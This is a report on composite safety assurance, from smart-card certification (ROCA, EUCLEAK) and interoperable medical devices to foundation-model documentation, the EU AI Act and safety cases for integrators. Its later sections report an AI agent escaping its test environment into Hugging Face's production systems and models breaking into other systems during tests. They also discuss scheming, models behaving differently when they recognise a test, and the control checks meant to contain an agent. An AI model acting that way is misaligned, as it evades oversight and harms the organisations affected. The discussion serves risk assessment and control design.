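Composite evaluation began as a European practice for smart cards. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria, CC:2022, added it to the standard and extended it to other layered products. CC:2022 calls the chip the "base component" and the software above it the "dependent component". The standard also has an older method for combining certified products, but that method covers attackers only up to enhanced-basic attack potential, which is too low for passports and payment cards. ISO/IEC (2026) is a newer edition of the standard's first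 part, dated May 2026, but the chip profile refers to CC:2022.

In January 2024, the European Commission adopted EUCC, the EU's own scheme based on Common Criteria. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the scheme builds on a framework that 17 member states already used, and it has two assurance levels based on the likelihood and impact of an incident. The regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines a composite product as one that depends on the security functions of an underlying product and that laboratories evaluate together with it. The underlying product must already have an EUCC certificate. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025) gives more detailed rules for the scheme.

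### ROCA

In October 2017, researchers led by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw, called ROCA, in an Infineon software library that smart cards used to generate keys for RSA encryption. RSA uses a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which the card must keep secret. The library chose the numbers behind its keys in too regular a way, so for common key lengths an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without access to the card.

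The researchers traced vulnerable keys back to at least 2012, so the flaw had gone unnoticed for about five years. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number could be a hundred to a thousand times higher. Laptop security chips also used the library. In Estonia, where people use their identity cards to sign contracts and log in to public services, the flaw affected about 750,000 cards. The government suspended the cards' digital certificates in November 2017 until the holders renewed them.

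The certificates had covered the faulty function. Infineon said at the time that BSI had certified the function as part of the library, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. Even if the chip's random number generator met its requirements, it could not prevent the weakness, which arose in the step that turned random numbers into keys. Many products used the same Infineon function, so evaluators could properly test the operating systems and applications built on it and still approve cards with weak keys.

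### EUCLEAK

The second flaw, also in an Infineon cryptographic library, concerned digital signatures. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that measurements of a chip while it signs can reveal its private key. Roche demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. He noted that people often regard such chips as unbreakable because they undergo the highest level of evaluation.

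Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* lists four affected product lines from the YubiKey's maker, Yubico, which has since replaced Infineon's library with its own. NinjaLab, Roche's company, lists Infineon's security microcontrollers in general as affected and notes that electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars use such chips. It had not checked whether the attack works on those products, so the total number of affected products is uncertain.

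EUCLEAK is harder to exploit than ROCA because the attacker needs physical access to the device, technical skill, custom software and equipment, which cost Roche about €11,000. NinjaLab therefore advises people to keep using their login keys, which still protect them against fake websites that steal passwords.

The flaw reflects badly on the certificates, however, because it falls under inherent information leakage, a threat that the chip profile explicitly requires chips to resist, even against attackers who open them in a laboratory. The evaluators had missed a familiar type of attack, and no integrator had broken an assumption.

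If each of the eighty evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it would be less than 2%. They all missed it, so either the chance of finding it was very small each time or the evaluations were far from independent. Both explanations are plausible. Laboratories work from shared lists of attacks, and a composite evaluation deliberately does not repeat the examination of the layer below. This reuse saves money, but it also lets a flaw in that layer reach many products, a concern that also applies to foundation models.

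The 18-month rule helps only partly. It makes laboratories re-examine products, and it works well when someone has published a new attack. But both flaws stayed hidden through years of such renewals, until researchers with no part in the certification examined the products.

### Certificates with narrow assumptions

Common Criteria also allows a developer to define the security problem too narrowly, though neither flaw arose that way. Its examples of assumptions include that the product will not be connected to an untrusted network and that users will not write down their passwords. A server certified on the first assumption could be compromised by the simplest attack from the internet without contradicting its certificate. Evaluators start from the developer's list of threats and assumptions, and the standard does not cover how the developer arrived at it.

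The protection profile behind Microsoft's EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 assumed a well-managed group of users who were not hostile. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro argued that this made the certificate nearly worthless for computers connected to the internet.

Defenders of the standard can answer that the assumptions are written down, so a buyer can act on them. For example, the buyer can put a firewall in front of a product that must not receive certain network traffic. Under Common Criteria, evaluators should also notice assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product. A good protection profile limits the developer's freedom further. The chip profile requires strict conformance and provides for extra assumptions only when a chip offers extra security functions. Chip makers wrote this profile and had an interest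 in achievable requirements, yet they accepted that an attacker may own the chip, open it and control its power supply.

This answer is strongest for composite products, because a laboratory compares the assumptions of one layer with the design of the next. A hospital that buys a certified server may have nobody to make that comparison. If its purchasing department looks only at the EAL, it learns how thoroughly the laboratory examined the server but not whether the server was meant to be connected to the hospital's network.

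## Medical devices designed to be combined

The machines around a hospital bed are often not connected to each other, so staff have to coordinate them. *An Overview of Regulatory and Trust Issues for the Integrated Clinical Environment*, by Hatcliff, Vasserman and colleagues, recounts the death of a 32-year-old woman after gall bladder surgery. The anaesthesiologist had stopped her ventilator so that her breathing would not blur an X-ray. The film got stuck under the operating table, and after helping to free it he forgot to restart the ventilator. A program connected to the ventilator and the X-ray machine could have paused the ventilator for the exposure and then restarted it.

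### A platform for devices from different makers

An *integrated clinical environment* (ICE) is a platform for running such programs. ASTM's *Medical Devices and Medical Systems* (F2761, 2013) is a standard that describes it as a way to join equipment from different manufacturers into one system for one seriously ill patient. A network controller carries readings and commands between the devices. A supervisor runs the programs, called apps, and a data logger records events for later investigations. The standard describes each part in only a few sentences, so researchers had to work out most of the requirements themselves.

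Hatcliff, Vasserman and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges of distributed risk management for medical application platforms*, explain the idea with a pump that lets patients give themselves extra doses of an opioid painkiller. An overdose can stop a patient's breathing. Their safety app works as follows:

1. The app lists the types of device it needs: a pump, and monitors for blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide and breathing rate.
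2. The supervisor looks for connected devices of these types that belong to the patient. If several fit, the clinician chooses one.
3. The app compares the readings with a stop condition.
4. If the readings suggest that the patient's breathing is failing, the app stops the pump and sounds an alarm.

The app doesn't require a particular brand of monitor, as long as the monitor's interface meets its requirements.

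Kansas State University and the University of Pennsylvania built a prototype platform with engineers from the FDA, the US regulator. The team demonstrated a painkiller app at a health technology conference in 2009. The Medical Device Plug-and-Play programme, which opened its laboratory in 2006 according to *Unified Open Hardware Platform for Digital X-Ray Devices*, developed an open-source version called OpenICE. The company DocBox sells a commercial platform, and the OR.NET project in Germany produced several related ones. Researchers have continued to find OpenICE useful. *An Open-Source, Interoperable Architecture for Generating Real-Time Surgical Team Cognitive Alerts* describes using it in 2023 to monitor the heart rates of a surgical team.

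Visitors to the 2009 demonstration liked the idea, but they commonly asked, "How are you going to get this by the FDA?"

### Approving combinations that nobody has tested

The FDA reviewed complete systems, so a manufacturer whose system had interchangeable parts needed approval for every combination. *Rationale and Architecture Principles for Medical Application Platforms* (Hatcliff, King and colleagues, 2012), which has an FDA co-author, calls this "pair-wise" regulation. If an app uses three types of device and each type comes in ten models, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations but only 30 devices. The researchers wanted the FDA to review the 30 devices, the platform and the apps separately.

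It was hard to decide who would be responsible for the combined system. On a shared aircraft computer, an expert integrator assembles and tests the parts before delivery. In an Integrated Clinical Environment (ICE), a clinician may connect devices at the bedside and start an app that nobody has tried with those device models. Hatcliff and colleagues proposed that the app's developer should usually take the integrator's role, because the app determines the medical purpose of the whole system.

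The usual method of risk analysis also suited these devices poorly. ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to start from the device's intended use and identify how it could harm patients. The maker of an oxygen monitor can't list an opioid overdose as a possible harm without knowing that the monitor will send data to an app that controls an opioid pump. The network controller has no medical purpose of its own.

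Hatcliff and colleagues therefore suggested that manufacturers should also state a technical purpose, such as delivering messages within a fixed time, and describe the systems the part is meant to join. They preferred that device and platform makers manage integration risks, because these companies know the technology best. IEC 80001, the standard for connecting medical devices to hospital networks, instead makes the hospital responsible for those risks.

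The FDA published guidance on interoperable devices in 2017. According to FDA's *Medical Device Interoperability*, the agency also recognises the ICE standard, now called AAMI 2700-1, and the AAMI/UL 2800 series, whose 2022 parts cover risks, development and integration. Weininger (2019), a set of slides by an FDA scientist, describes general, architecture-specific and application-specific levels of AAMI/UL 2800. Manufacturers can use these standards to produce comparable evidence, but FDA recognition of a standard does not approve any combination of devices in advance.

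### Three device types for insulin delivery

The FDA made more progress with a much narrower system. In automated insulin delivery, a monitor measures glucose under the skin of a person with diabetes, a controller calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can make glucose fall dangerously low.

Manufacturers had also sold such devices as fixed sets. Innolitics' *MiniMed 630G System* reproduces an FDA record that lists the pump, sensor, transmitter, blood glucose meter and even the test strips by name. Between 2018 and 2019, the FDA instead created a separate device type for each of the three jobs:

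| Device type | Job | First device | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Sends glucose readings to other devices | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 |
| Alternate controller enabled pump | Delivers a drug on commands from a separate controller | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 2019 |
| Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Calculates doses and commands the pump | Tandem Control-IQ | December 2019 |

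New types of device in the US automatically start in class III, the highest risk class. The FDA moved these three to class II and set "special controls", which are conditions that every device of the type must meet. Other manufacturers can then use a shorter procedure by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For example, the FDA cleared Tandem's Mobi pump under the pump regulation, without making it part of a fixed system (FDA, 2023).

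### The accuracy limits for monitors

FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) contains the regulation for monitors, 21 CFR 862.1355. The manufacturer has to run a clinical study that compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. In adults, the readings must meet these limits:

| Monitor's reading | Narrow margin | Wide margin | Not allowed |
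|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL | Any blood value above 180 mg/dL |
| 70–180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | – |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | Any blood value below 70 mg/dL |
| All readings | More than 87% within 20% | – | – |

The percentages apply to a confidence bound and not to the raw study result. For the narrow margin at low readings, "the lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bound must exceed 85 percent". If a share q of n readings falls within the margin, the bound is approximately

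q − 1.645√(q(1 − q)/n).

Suppose 88% of the low readings are within 15 mg/dL. With 100 readings, the bound is 82.7% and the monitor fails, but with 1,000 it is 86.3% and the monitor passes. A manufacturer therefore can't pass with a small study and a lucky result. The formula assumes independent readings, but readings from one sensor tend to share the same error, so a real study needs a method that accounts for this.

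The FDA did not explain in its order how it chose the limits, but setting separate limits for each glucose range catches failures that an overall limit can miss. Suppose 3% of a patient's readings are low and a monitor gets all of these wrong. If 95% of its other readings are within 20% of the blood value, its overall share is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. The monitor would pass an overall limit of 87% even though it can't be trusted when glucose is dangerously low, but it would fail the separate limit for low readings.

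The FDA sorts the results by the monitor's reading rather than the true glucose value. This suits controller designers, because a controller must act on the reading alone.

### Designing a controller around the limits

Suppose the monitor reads 200 mg/dL. If the reading is within 40% of the true value g, then

0.6g ≤ 200 ≤ 1.4g,

so g is between 143 and 333 mg/dL. For readings above 180 mg/dL as a group, more than 99% have to be this close.

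The rest of the example uses invented numbers. One unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the target is 110 mg/dL. A full correction from a reading of 200 takes 1.8 units and lowers glucose by 90 mg/dL. If the true value is 143, the patient's glucose falls to 53, which is dangerously low. If the controller gives only 60% of the correction, glucose falls by 54, to 89. The designer can choose this 60% without knowing who made the monitor.

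The percentages don't show the designer how errors are distributed among sensors. A monitor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If 1% are badly wrong, each sensor might produce about three isolated errors a day, which a controller can smooth out. Or one sensor in 100 might be wrong all day. The FDA partly addresses this by requiring consistent performance for as long as the patient wears the sensor. It also limits false trends. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse.

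The FDA sets no comparable accuracy percentages for pumps. Its *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires the manufacturer to publish how accurately the pump delivers small, medium and large doses. For continuous delivery, the manufacturer must include the worst over-delivery and under-delivery seen in tests. A controller designer can use these figures much as a car maker uses those in a chip's safety manual, but has to check them again for each pump.

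### How interchangeable the devices are

Patients still can't connect every monitor to every controller. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) allows a controller to take readings only from monitors cleared under the monitor regulation, and to command only pumps cleared under the pump regulation, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. The controller's manufacturer must also set specifications for connected devices and have a plan for ensuring that the devices meet them. The label must list the compatible devices and the configurations in which patients can use them.

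A glucose monitor cleared under 21 CFR 862.1355 may not be intended for use with automated insulin dosing. The FDA's product database has one code under that regulation for monitors that can feed automated dosing and another for monitors that are not for use with it. The FreeStyle Libre 2 monitor in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* has the second code. A controller maker who checked only the regulation number could therefore choose a monitor whose intended use excludes automated dosing.

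The controller's manufacturer acts as the integrator. It has to provide clinical data for the controller's intended use, keep treatment safe when a connection drops, and agree with the other manufacturers on who will handle complaints and investigate accidents. Both the controller and the pump must record commands, confirmations, faults and lost connections, because otherwise three companies could each blame another for a wrong dose.

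This arrangement avoids much of what made the ICE difficult. It involves only three kinds of device, and the quantity the monitor sends to the controller has an accepted laboratory measurement. A platform for all hospital devices would need similar limits for oxygen, breathing rate, air pressure and many other quantities, and the right limits could differ between apps.

### Failures in connected devices

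In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app that connects to its t:slim X2 pump. A fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly, and the additional Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than the user expected and stop delivering insulin. By mid-April there were reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. The FDA's minimum requirements for a pump's interface include reporting the battery level but don't limit how much battery a connected device may use.

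A component can also change after it is cleared. In a March 2025 warning letter to Dexcom, the FDA objected that the company had changed a part of its glucose sensors without a new clearance, and that the changed sensors were less accurate. Controllers that relied on the original accuracy would have had no direct way to detect the change.

### Foundation models inside medical devices

Regulators in the US, the UK and the EU decide whether software is a medical device mainly by what its manufacturer intends it to do. A general-purpose chatbot therefore doesn't become a medical device just because a doctor asks it a medical question. If a company builds the same model into a product for diagnosing pneumonia, that product is a medical device and the company has to justify it. US law also exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

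The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to devices that use generative AI. The FDA asked what evidence manufacturers should provide before sale, how they should manage risks and how they should monitor performance afterwards. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered generative AI for mental health. The FDA had not yet authorised any such device, so the committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats depression in adults. It then considered how the evidence should change if, for example, people could buy the product without a prescription. Each version used the same language model, and only the intended use and the patients changed.

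Clearances follow the same pattern. In early 2025, the company Aidoc announced FDA clearance for software that flags possible rib fractures on CT scans and runs on Aidoc's own foundation model for medical images. The clearance did not cover anything else the model might be able to detect.

Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on software that listens to consultations, software that only transcribes speech is generally not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has tested products in its AI Airlock programme, including Philips software that drafts the concluding section of radiology reports. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation applies to the finished device, while the AI Act puts separate duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Meeting those duties does not show that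 the model is suitable for a medical task.

Regulators examine the model as part of a device. They can ask how the manufacturer chose and tested the model and how it will control changes, and the rules for off-the-shelf software described earlier also apply to models from outside suppliers. Since late 2024, FDA guidance has set out how a manufacturer can get certain future changes to an AI-enabled device approved in advance. Advance approval is of limited help if the model's provider makes a change the manufacturer didn't plan for.

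A provider that wants to keep details from its customers could use an FDA master file, which lets a supplier send confidential information directly to the FDA and lets device makers refer to the file in their own applications. The FDA reviews the file for each application but does not approve it separately. This resembles the restricted reports on security chips, except that the supplier's part has no certificate.

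None of these procedures gives a language model the status of a compliant glucose monitor. To create such a status for a model that summarises patient records, the FDA would need an equivalent of the laboratory glucose test that could determine how far a summary departs from the correct one. It would also need error limits that suit more than one use, even though a missing allergy might be harmless in a summary for the billing department and fatal in one for a surgeon.

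### A proposal to approve the models themselves

For *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models with class III medical devices. It concluded that the models were at least as complex as these devices and potentially just as dangerous, and that they could cause wider harm because so many products depend on them.

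The institute recommended that developers be required to prove a foundation model is safe and get regulators' approval before it goes on the market. Outside auditors would examine the model, and regulators could demand evidence. In high-risk areas, the finished application would need a second approval, and existing agencies would review uses in their own fields. Developers would also have to notify regulators of large training runs, report incidents and withdraw models that turned out to be harmful.

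The institute itself noted that high compliance costs could favour large companies and that regulators might depend too heavily on the industry's expertise. It also acknowledged that the FDA mostly assesses safety and effectiveness in narrow contexts, whereas foundation models have no single context and can have unexpected capabilities.

This last difficulty is the most serious for the comparison with medical devices. When the FDA approves a heart valve, it weighs the benefits for a defined group of patients against the risks. To give a language model a general approval, a regulator would have to weigh the benefits of all its uses, from writing advertisements to summarising medical records, against all their risks. The regulator could more realistically use the first approval to assess properties that matter in almost any product, such as how well the developer protects the model from theft,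 and leave the medical questions to the second. The institute's two-stage proposal allows for this, but a hospital software company would then have to provide nearly all the evidence that the model's summaries are safe for patients.

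## What foundation model providers tell the companies that build on them

A company that builds a product on a foundation model usually works from four kinds of document, which together are the closest thing to a safety manual that most such companies get. The *system card* reports the provider's tests of the model and the risks they revealed. The *usage policy* lists what customers may not do. Developer documentation explains how to send requests to the model, and a retirement schedule shows when the provider will switch off old versions.

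### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to prepare information for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, and to keep it up to date. The information must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Providers may still protect their trade secrets. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is intended for, and the kinds of system it can go into;
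- the usage policy and the licence;
- the release date and the methods of distribution;
- how the model works with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions;
- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools;
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected it.

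Most of this list helps an engineer connect the model to a product. It doesn't include an error rate, a record of known failures, or the conditions under which a performance claim holds. An integrator could argue that the general duty to explain limitations covers these, but the Act does not specify how precise the explanation must be.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. The exemption does not apply to models with *systemic risk*, a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

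The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Under its transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard form and give integrators the parts meant for them. They also answer requests for further information that an integrator needs, normally within 14 days. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* and OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* are web pages for such requests.

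A separate chapter of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. Its chairs drafted it assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. These providers assess risks before release and report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They recognise that they should consider the software customers may integrate the model into, as far as they can foresee it. They also recognise the importance of cooperating with integrators, which "may involve" agreements to share information.

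The AI Office therefore learns more about a model's risks than an integrator does. A developer writing software for a security chip doesn't see the full evaluation either, but must receive every recommendation on secure use. The Code's principle on cooperation doesn't require model providers to give integrators every such recommendation.

### Forbidden uses and engineering conditions

Usage policies consist mostly of legal restrictions. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in medicine or in product safety components without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to check advice on matters such as health or law before it reaches a consumer.

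An engineering condition lets the integrator determine when a claim about the model holds. Suppose a provider guaranteed that its model copies the dose correctly from at least 999 in 1,000 hospital letters if the letters are typed, in English and no longer than ten pages. In the contract notation, these restrictions on the letters are the assumption A, and the rate of at least 999 in 1,000 is the guarantee G. A hospital could check whether its letters meet A and decide whether G is good enough.

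A restriction only defines which uses are permitted, so the hospital can show from it that its own use is allowed, but can't infer anything about the dose.

Meta's card for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, lists eight supported languages and puts use in other languages out of scope. This is closer to an engineering condition, because an integrator can check whether its users write in one of the eight. The card also gives scores on standard tests, but these don't guarantee an error rate for the integrator's own task.

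The requirement for human review resembles an assumption of use in a safety manual, such as the external watchdog for the steering chip. The chip supplier can calculate which faults the watchdog must catch and how often they occur, but a provider who requires human review does not say how many errors the reviewer will meet or how hard they are to notice. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) adds that oversight can fail because people can't see how the AI reached its decision, or because they don't feel safe disagreeing with it at work.

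### Comparison with a safety manual

Providers can do more than the law requires. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which Partnership on AI wrote with companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends that providers tell integrators about intended uses, limitations and ways to reduce risks. For narrow, openly released models, it lists this as a recommended practice rather than part of the minimum.

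The table compares a car chip's safety documents with Annex XII and with examples of what providers publish or the guidance recommends:

| Item | Car chip | Annex XII | Provider documents and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended functions | Assumed safety requirements with an ASIL | Intended tasks and suitable kinds of system | Broad uses, such as conversation or writing code |
| Required performance | Reaction times and failure rates | None | Test scores, which are measurements and not guarantees |
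| Conditions of use | Voltage, external circuits, checks by the software | Technical means of integration, input limits, usage policy | Supported languages; human review for some uses |
| Known failures | A list of failure modes with their rates | No list; only the general duty to explain limitations | Results and weaknesses described in system cards |
| Defect notices | Corrections that the integrator has to assess | None | Partnership on AI advises notifying partners of significant incidents |
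| Change notices | A changed part needs a new analysis | Up-to-date documentation, but no advance notice | Notice before a version's retirement |
| Support period | A stated lifetime, such as 15 or 20 years | None | Retirement dates, often within a year or two of release |

The integrator has the most work to do on the rows for performance and known failures. A chip supplier's analysis lets the integrator calculate how much the failure rate rises when a condition isn't met. A system card may report that a model gave wrong answers to 5% of medical exam questions, but a company that uses the model to summarise discharge letters can't use that figure to work out what share of its letters will have a wrong dose, so it has to measure that itself. The next row is easier to fill because providers could publish defects by version without solving any research problem.

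### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

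According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set focused on what providers tell integrators.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt whether the Act applies to tests before a model goes on sale. A Commission official thought it could apply if such an escape affected the EU market. By mid-October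 2026 the Commission had found no breach in these cases and imposed no penalty.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets integrators complain that a provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. They must email a signed form, explain why they count as a downstream provider and give the Commission enough information to assess the complaint (PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). The AI Office can use a complaint to open an inquiry, but the complaint doesn't itself lead to a penalty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

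This channel should help a company whose provider refuses to supply the Annex XII information. It is much less useful to a company that has received all of that information but still has no error rate for its task.

In extreme cases, the Commission can go further and "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). If it withdrew a model that runs on the provider's computers, every European product that depends on that model could lose a component at once, including products in which the model had caused no trouble.

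### Short-lived models in long-lived products

Providers can also withdraw model versions for commercial reasons. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers as a preview in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April and switched it off in July, after less than five months. Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, announced its retirement in August 2025 and removed it from its own service that October, after about 16 months. These are only two examples, and a preview is expected to be short-lived, but the carmaker's chip may have a stated lifetime of 15 years.

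Let T be the product's service life, L the time for which a model version is available, and v the time the integrator needs to validate it before use. Each version then gives L − v of useful service, and the product needs about

T/(L − v)

versions during its life. With T = 180 months, L = 16 and v = 6, that is 18 versions, or 17 replacements after the first. For a medical device with a service life of ten years, it is 12 versions. These figures assume that a suitable new version is always available on time and that the integrator starts validating it on the day of its release.

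The notice period also matters. Anthropic gave about two and a half months' notice before retiring Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An integrator that began validating a successor at the announcement and needed six months to do it would have had no accepted model for about three and a half months. A carmaker could perhaps switch off a voice assistant for that long, but a hospital that had reorganised its work around automatic summaries would need staff who could still write summaries themselves.

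Developers can reduce unexpected changes by *pinning* a version, which means requesting a specific dated model instead of the provider's latest one. Their test results then remain relevant for longer. But a pinned model keeps its known weaknesses, and the provider may still change the filters or other software around it. The provider can also retire the model, whereas MTU could go on running its old compiler after the supplier stopped supporting it.

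An integrator with open weights has the same advantage. It can store a copy, run it for 15 years and repeat an old test on exactly the same model. But it must maintain the computers and software that run the model, and there may be nobody obliged to fix a flaw discovered in year eight. If the integrator retrains the model to fix the flaw, it must assess the result as a new component.

Partnership on AI points out that developers who release weights can't decommission the systems that others build with them. This protects a carmaker from having its model suddenly retired. It also means that when a dangerous flaw is discovered, each company using the weights has to find out about it and update its own products. The exemption for open-source models makes this harder, because an integrator may have full control of the weights but no right to the Annex XII information.

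### Building a safety case on a closed model

Companies that build on closed models, whose weights the provider does not release, have to supply much of the missing evidence themselves. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) address companies that use these models in safety-critical products, such as assistants that talk to patients and systems that explain a self-driving car's decisions as it makes them. The paper finds that the models' development can be more complex than established assurance methods, which depend on a specific context, were designed to handle.

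Feakins and colleagues divide the integrator's problem into upstream and downstream considerations. McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" for properties that do not depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or its readiness to explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in its actual surroundings, such as a car on particular roads in particular weather. An integrator needs both, because a model that refuses to help bomb makers may still confuse two drugs with similar names, but providers test mostly for upstream properties.

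Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device companies, advises manufacturers to evaluate a general-purpose model for their specific intended use. It recommends that they look for limitations and unusual cases, involve clinicians and patient representatives, and test whether people can manipulate the model. The advice is sensible, but a manufacturer who can't see inside the model may have to repeat much of the work for each new version.

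In August 2026, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and four colleagues worked through an example about RobotCorp, the fictional company introduced earlier, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wants its Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write some of the robots' software.

Google DeepMind had published a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with its users' intentions. The case argued that Gemini 2.5 lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm in this way. Barrett and colleagues tried to use it as the supplier's half of RobotCorp's argument, but it did not fit:

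- **Surroundings.** The claim covered deployment inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. A customer buys the model without that oversight.
- **Size of the harm.** Reviewers of the case took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, and it also counted injuries and deaths.
- **Open objections.** A model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. The tools and memory in a finished product might also give the model abilities that it lacked when Google tested it.

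The researchers therefore wrote a case for RobotCorp's own configuration of the agent and left the base model outside its boundary. The case's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, divided as follows:

1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000.

Separate safety cases would cover malice and mistakes. For scheming, RobotCorp would rely mainly on limits built into the robot's hardware and on checks before the agent's code enters the product. Each change would have to match an approved requirement and be examined with tools that the agent can't alter. Two people would review any change relevant to safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation, so that it could not influence them. RobotCorp would also check for harmful behaviour spread across several changes that each seem harmless.

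If RobotCorp moved from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, or changed the permissions, the agent would no longer be allowed to add code to the product and could only propose changes until the new configuration had passed the tests. This resembles how a changed application is accepted on a shared aircraft computer, except that nobody could show in advance which of the model's behaviours the update had left unchanged.

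The example is far from a finished safety case. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 target, and most of the evidence for the new controls does not exist yet. They therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for further work on the controls.

Under one proposal, providers would supply component safety cases with explicit assumptions of use, as suppliers of car and railway components do. Providers would also describe how the model can fail, estimate its reliability, and publish test results tied to an identified configuration. Integrators could then judge how strong their own controls need to be.

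The most useful component case would show that a model can't cause a given harm, regardless of the oversight around it. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that models' abilities are growing. A provider could instead argue that its model is safe because it reliably shares its users' aims, but the researchers know of no provider that has done so.

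## Specifying, testing and containing a foundation model as a component

To supply a component safety case, a provider would first have to state what its model does, precisely enough for somebody to check. An operating system kernel's supplier can do this because the kernel offers a short list of services, each with a defined correct result. A language model, however, accepts any text and has no fixed list of tasks it can perform.

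The main obstacle with a language model is that the meaning of "correct" changes with the request. The number of possible prompts is a lesser obstacle. If a model distinguishes 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments, and nobody can test more than a tiny share of them. But the number of programs a kernel can run is also unlimited, and that didn't prevent the seL4 proofs.

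Suppose a model reads a typed prescription and passes the dose to the syringe pump. The table lists some guarantees its provider might consider:

| Possible guarantee | What a checker needs to know |
|---|---|
| The answer has the form of a number followed by a unit | Only the answer |
| Every number in the answer also occurs in the prescription | The prescription |
| The answer contains no usable instructions for making a nerve agent | Enough chemistry to tell instructions from textbook knowledge |
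| The answer is the dose the patient should receive now | The prescription and how the hospital writes prescriptions |
| The answer leaves out nothing the reader needs | Who the reader is and what they will do next |

The first two could apply in any product, and ordinary software can enforce them. The last two matter most to the patient, but a provider who doesn't know the hospital can't define them.

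According to ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, the choice of training data in machine learning takes the place of a written specification. Individual requirements, such as how to round a dose, are only implicit in the data. A vague specification also makes it hard to decide how much safety is enough, because the definition of a safety function depends on the specification.

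### Requirements derived from a known car

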